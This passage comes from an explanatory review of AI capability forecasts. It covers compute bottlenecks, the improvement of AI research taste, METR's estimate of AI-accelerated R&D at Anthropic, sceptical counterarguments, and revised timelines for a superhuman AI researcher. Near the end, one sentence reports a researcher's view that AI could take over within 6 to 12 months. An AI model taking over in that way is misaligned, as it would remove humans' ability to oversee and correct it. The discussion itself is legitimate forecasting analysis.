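The estimate is unreliable, as Ho and Whitfill themselves argue. Laboratories borrow ideas from outside, and growth rates from when people did the research may not apply when millions of AI researchers do it. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to measure how much compute matters, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets.

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* describes a less severe limit: a maximum speed of progress if compute is fixed. If that maximum is 100 times today's pace, progress can't go faster, however numerous, fast or intelligent AI researchers become. The AI Futures Model limits only the number of experiments, so better research taste can still make each one more valuable.

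Experience alone doesn't settle which is right. A brilliant researcher can avoid ten useless experiments or design one that answers the same question with less compute. But some facts about very large models may appear only in very large training runs, and good taste can't replace those runs. Lifland also expects laboratories with abundant AI labour to shift towards research that needs less compute, and the AI Futures Model leaves out this shift.

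### How fast taste will improve

In the AI Futures Model, the gap between a median and a top researcher delays AI but doesn't stop it. AI's research taste improves by a fixed number of human standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. Lifland now estimates 2.3 (up from 2.1 in December 2025), Halstead 2.69 and Kokotajlo 3. At the current estimates, AI would go from the median to the 99.9th percentile in 12 to 16 months at the 2025 pace, and sooner if AI was already speeding up research.

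Kokotajlo and colleagues based the original rate on how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures, such as chess ratings and exam scores. Questions of taste often lack the clear right answers that chess and exams have. Models released over nine months showed no clear improvement on TASTE, which tests agreement with experienced safety researchers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports a more favourable result from P-Zero Research, whose preliminary tests put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts, but on tasks with verifiable answers.

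These results are compatible if AI learns one kind of taste faster than another. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, November 2026) splits taste into two skills in a modified version of the AI Futures Model. The first is judging whether an improvement in a small experiment will carry over to a large one. Laboratories can train AI on this because a large run eventually shows whether the judgment was right. The second is judging whether the measured result reflects anything valuable, such as a model that is more useful outside the test.

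If both skills improve by three standard deviations a year, ronbodkin's model predicts that AI will match top experts at virtually all intellectual work in June 2027. Slowing only judgement, which is hard to check, to half a standard deviation a year moves the date to February 2029. At that rate, going from median to top judgement would take about six years of ordinary progress. The slower rate is an assumption, but the change in date shows that forecasts can be very sensitive to a skill that few tests measure.

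### What researchers report about the speed-up

In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues 2026) converts this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, close to 2^0.8.

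This greatly surprised them. Less than three months earlier, an acceleration that large by November had less than a 4% chance even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. They also stress that this acceleration is a much bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because compute limits how far extra labour speeds up research.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that extra experiment compute might explain much of the acceleration. METR found that faster growth in *training* compute was not a major cause, but did not rule out experiment compute. Tadepalli calculates that experiment compute at twice its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helped no more than before. A company whose researchers are becoming more productive has good reason to give them more compute, so some increase is likely.

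Tadepalli also doubts Anthropic researchers' estimates of how much AI speeds them up, which reached 12-fold in informal Slack polls in October. Tadepalli had earlier used a more cautious 7-fold figure to explain METR's estimate. If research progress is proportional to speed but only to the square root of headcount, a team working 7 times as fast makes as much progress as a team 49 times as large working at normal speed. Anthropic should then prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing AI, which Tadepalli finds hard to believe.

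OpenAI asked its researchers about such trade-offs directly. By Tadepalli's account, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to use current frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Losing 40% of the staff is worthwhile if the newer AI makes each remaining person about 1.3 times as fast (1/√0.6). Asking about trade-offs is better than asking researchers to estimate a speedup, because they have to compare AI with something they value. But the answer measures only the gain over GPT-5.2, which already helped, so the full speedup from AI is larger than 1.3 times.

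DeepMind reported no significant acceleration and still caught up on public benchmarks, which also suggests a smaller effect. Tadepalli thinks catching up without accelerating would be surprising if better internal models were already decisive. Anthropic could be an exception, but one company's acceleration over a single year is a weak basis for extrapolating a feedback loop.

### Forecasts as of December 2026

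The AI Futures Project's dates have moved much earlier within a year:

| Made in | Forecast event | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last row is the most striking because a superhuman AI researcher comes after an automated coder in the model. Some of the movement came before METR's report. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder to mid-2028.

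Lifland and colleagues compared several methods for the November forecast. They got July or September 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher by linearly extrapolating the recent improvement in research taste, and mid-2028 by extrapolating staff estimates of the speed-up. Keeping only the full-model simulations that matched a 1.7-fold acceleration gave a median of February 2027.

The February date deserves the least weight. Matching simulations were rare, and in the typical match AI already had the taste of a median researcher by September 2026. TASTE and the trials of agents on unpublished research questions suggest that the models they tested were still below that level, although those models were not the newest. When Lifland and colleagues also required the acceleration in May to be only 1.2-fold, the predicted date moved later.

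All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65%. Other forecasters have changed their minds too. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

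Tadepalli does not expect superintelligence in 2027, partly because of doubts about the acceleration. Another reason is that even an AI that could do all of AI research would need to become expert in other fields, and the data for that may be slow to collect. METR's report covers only the automation of AI research, so its findings are no reason to revise a forecast based on this later obstacle.
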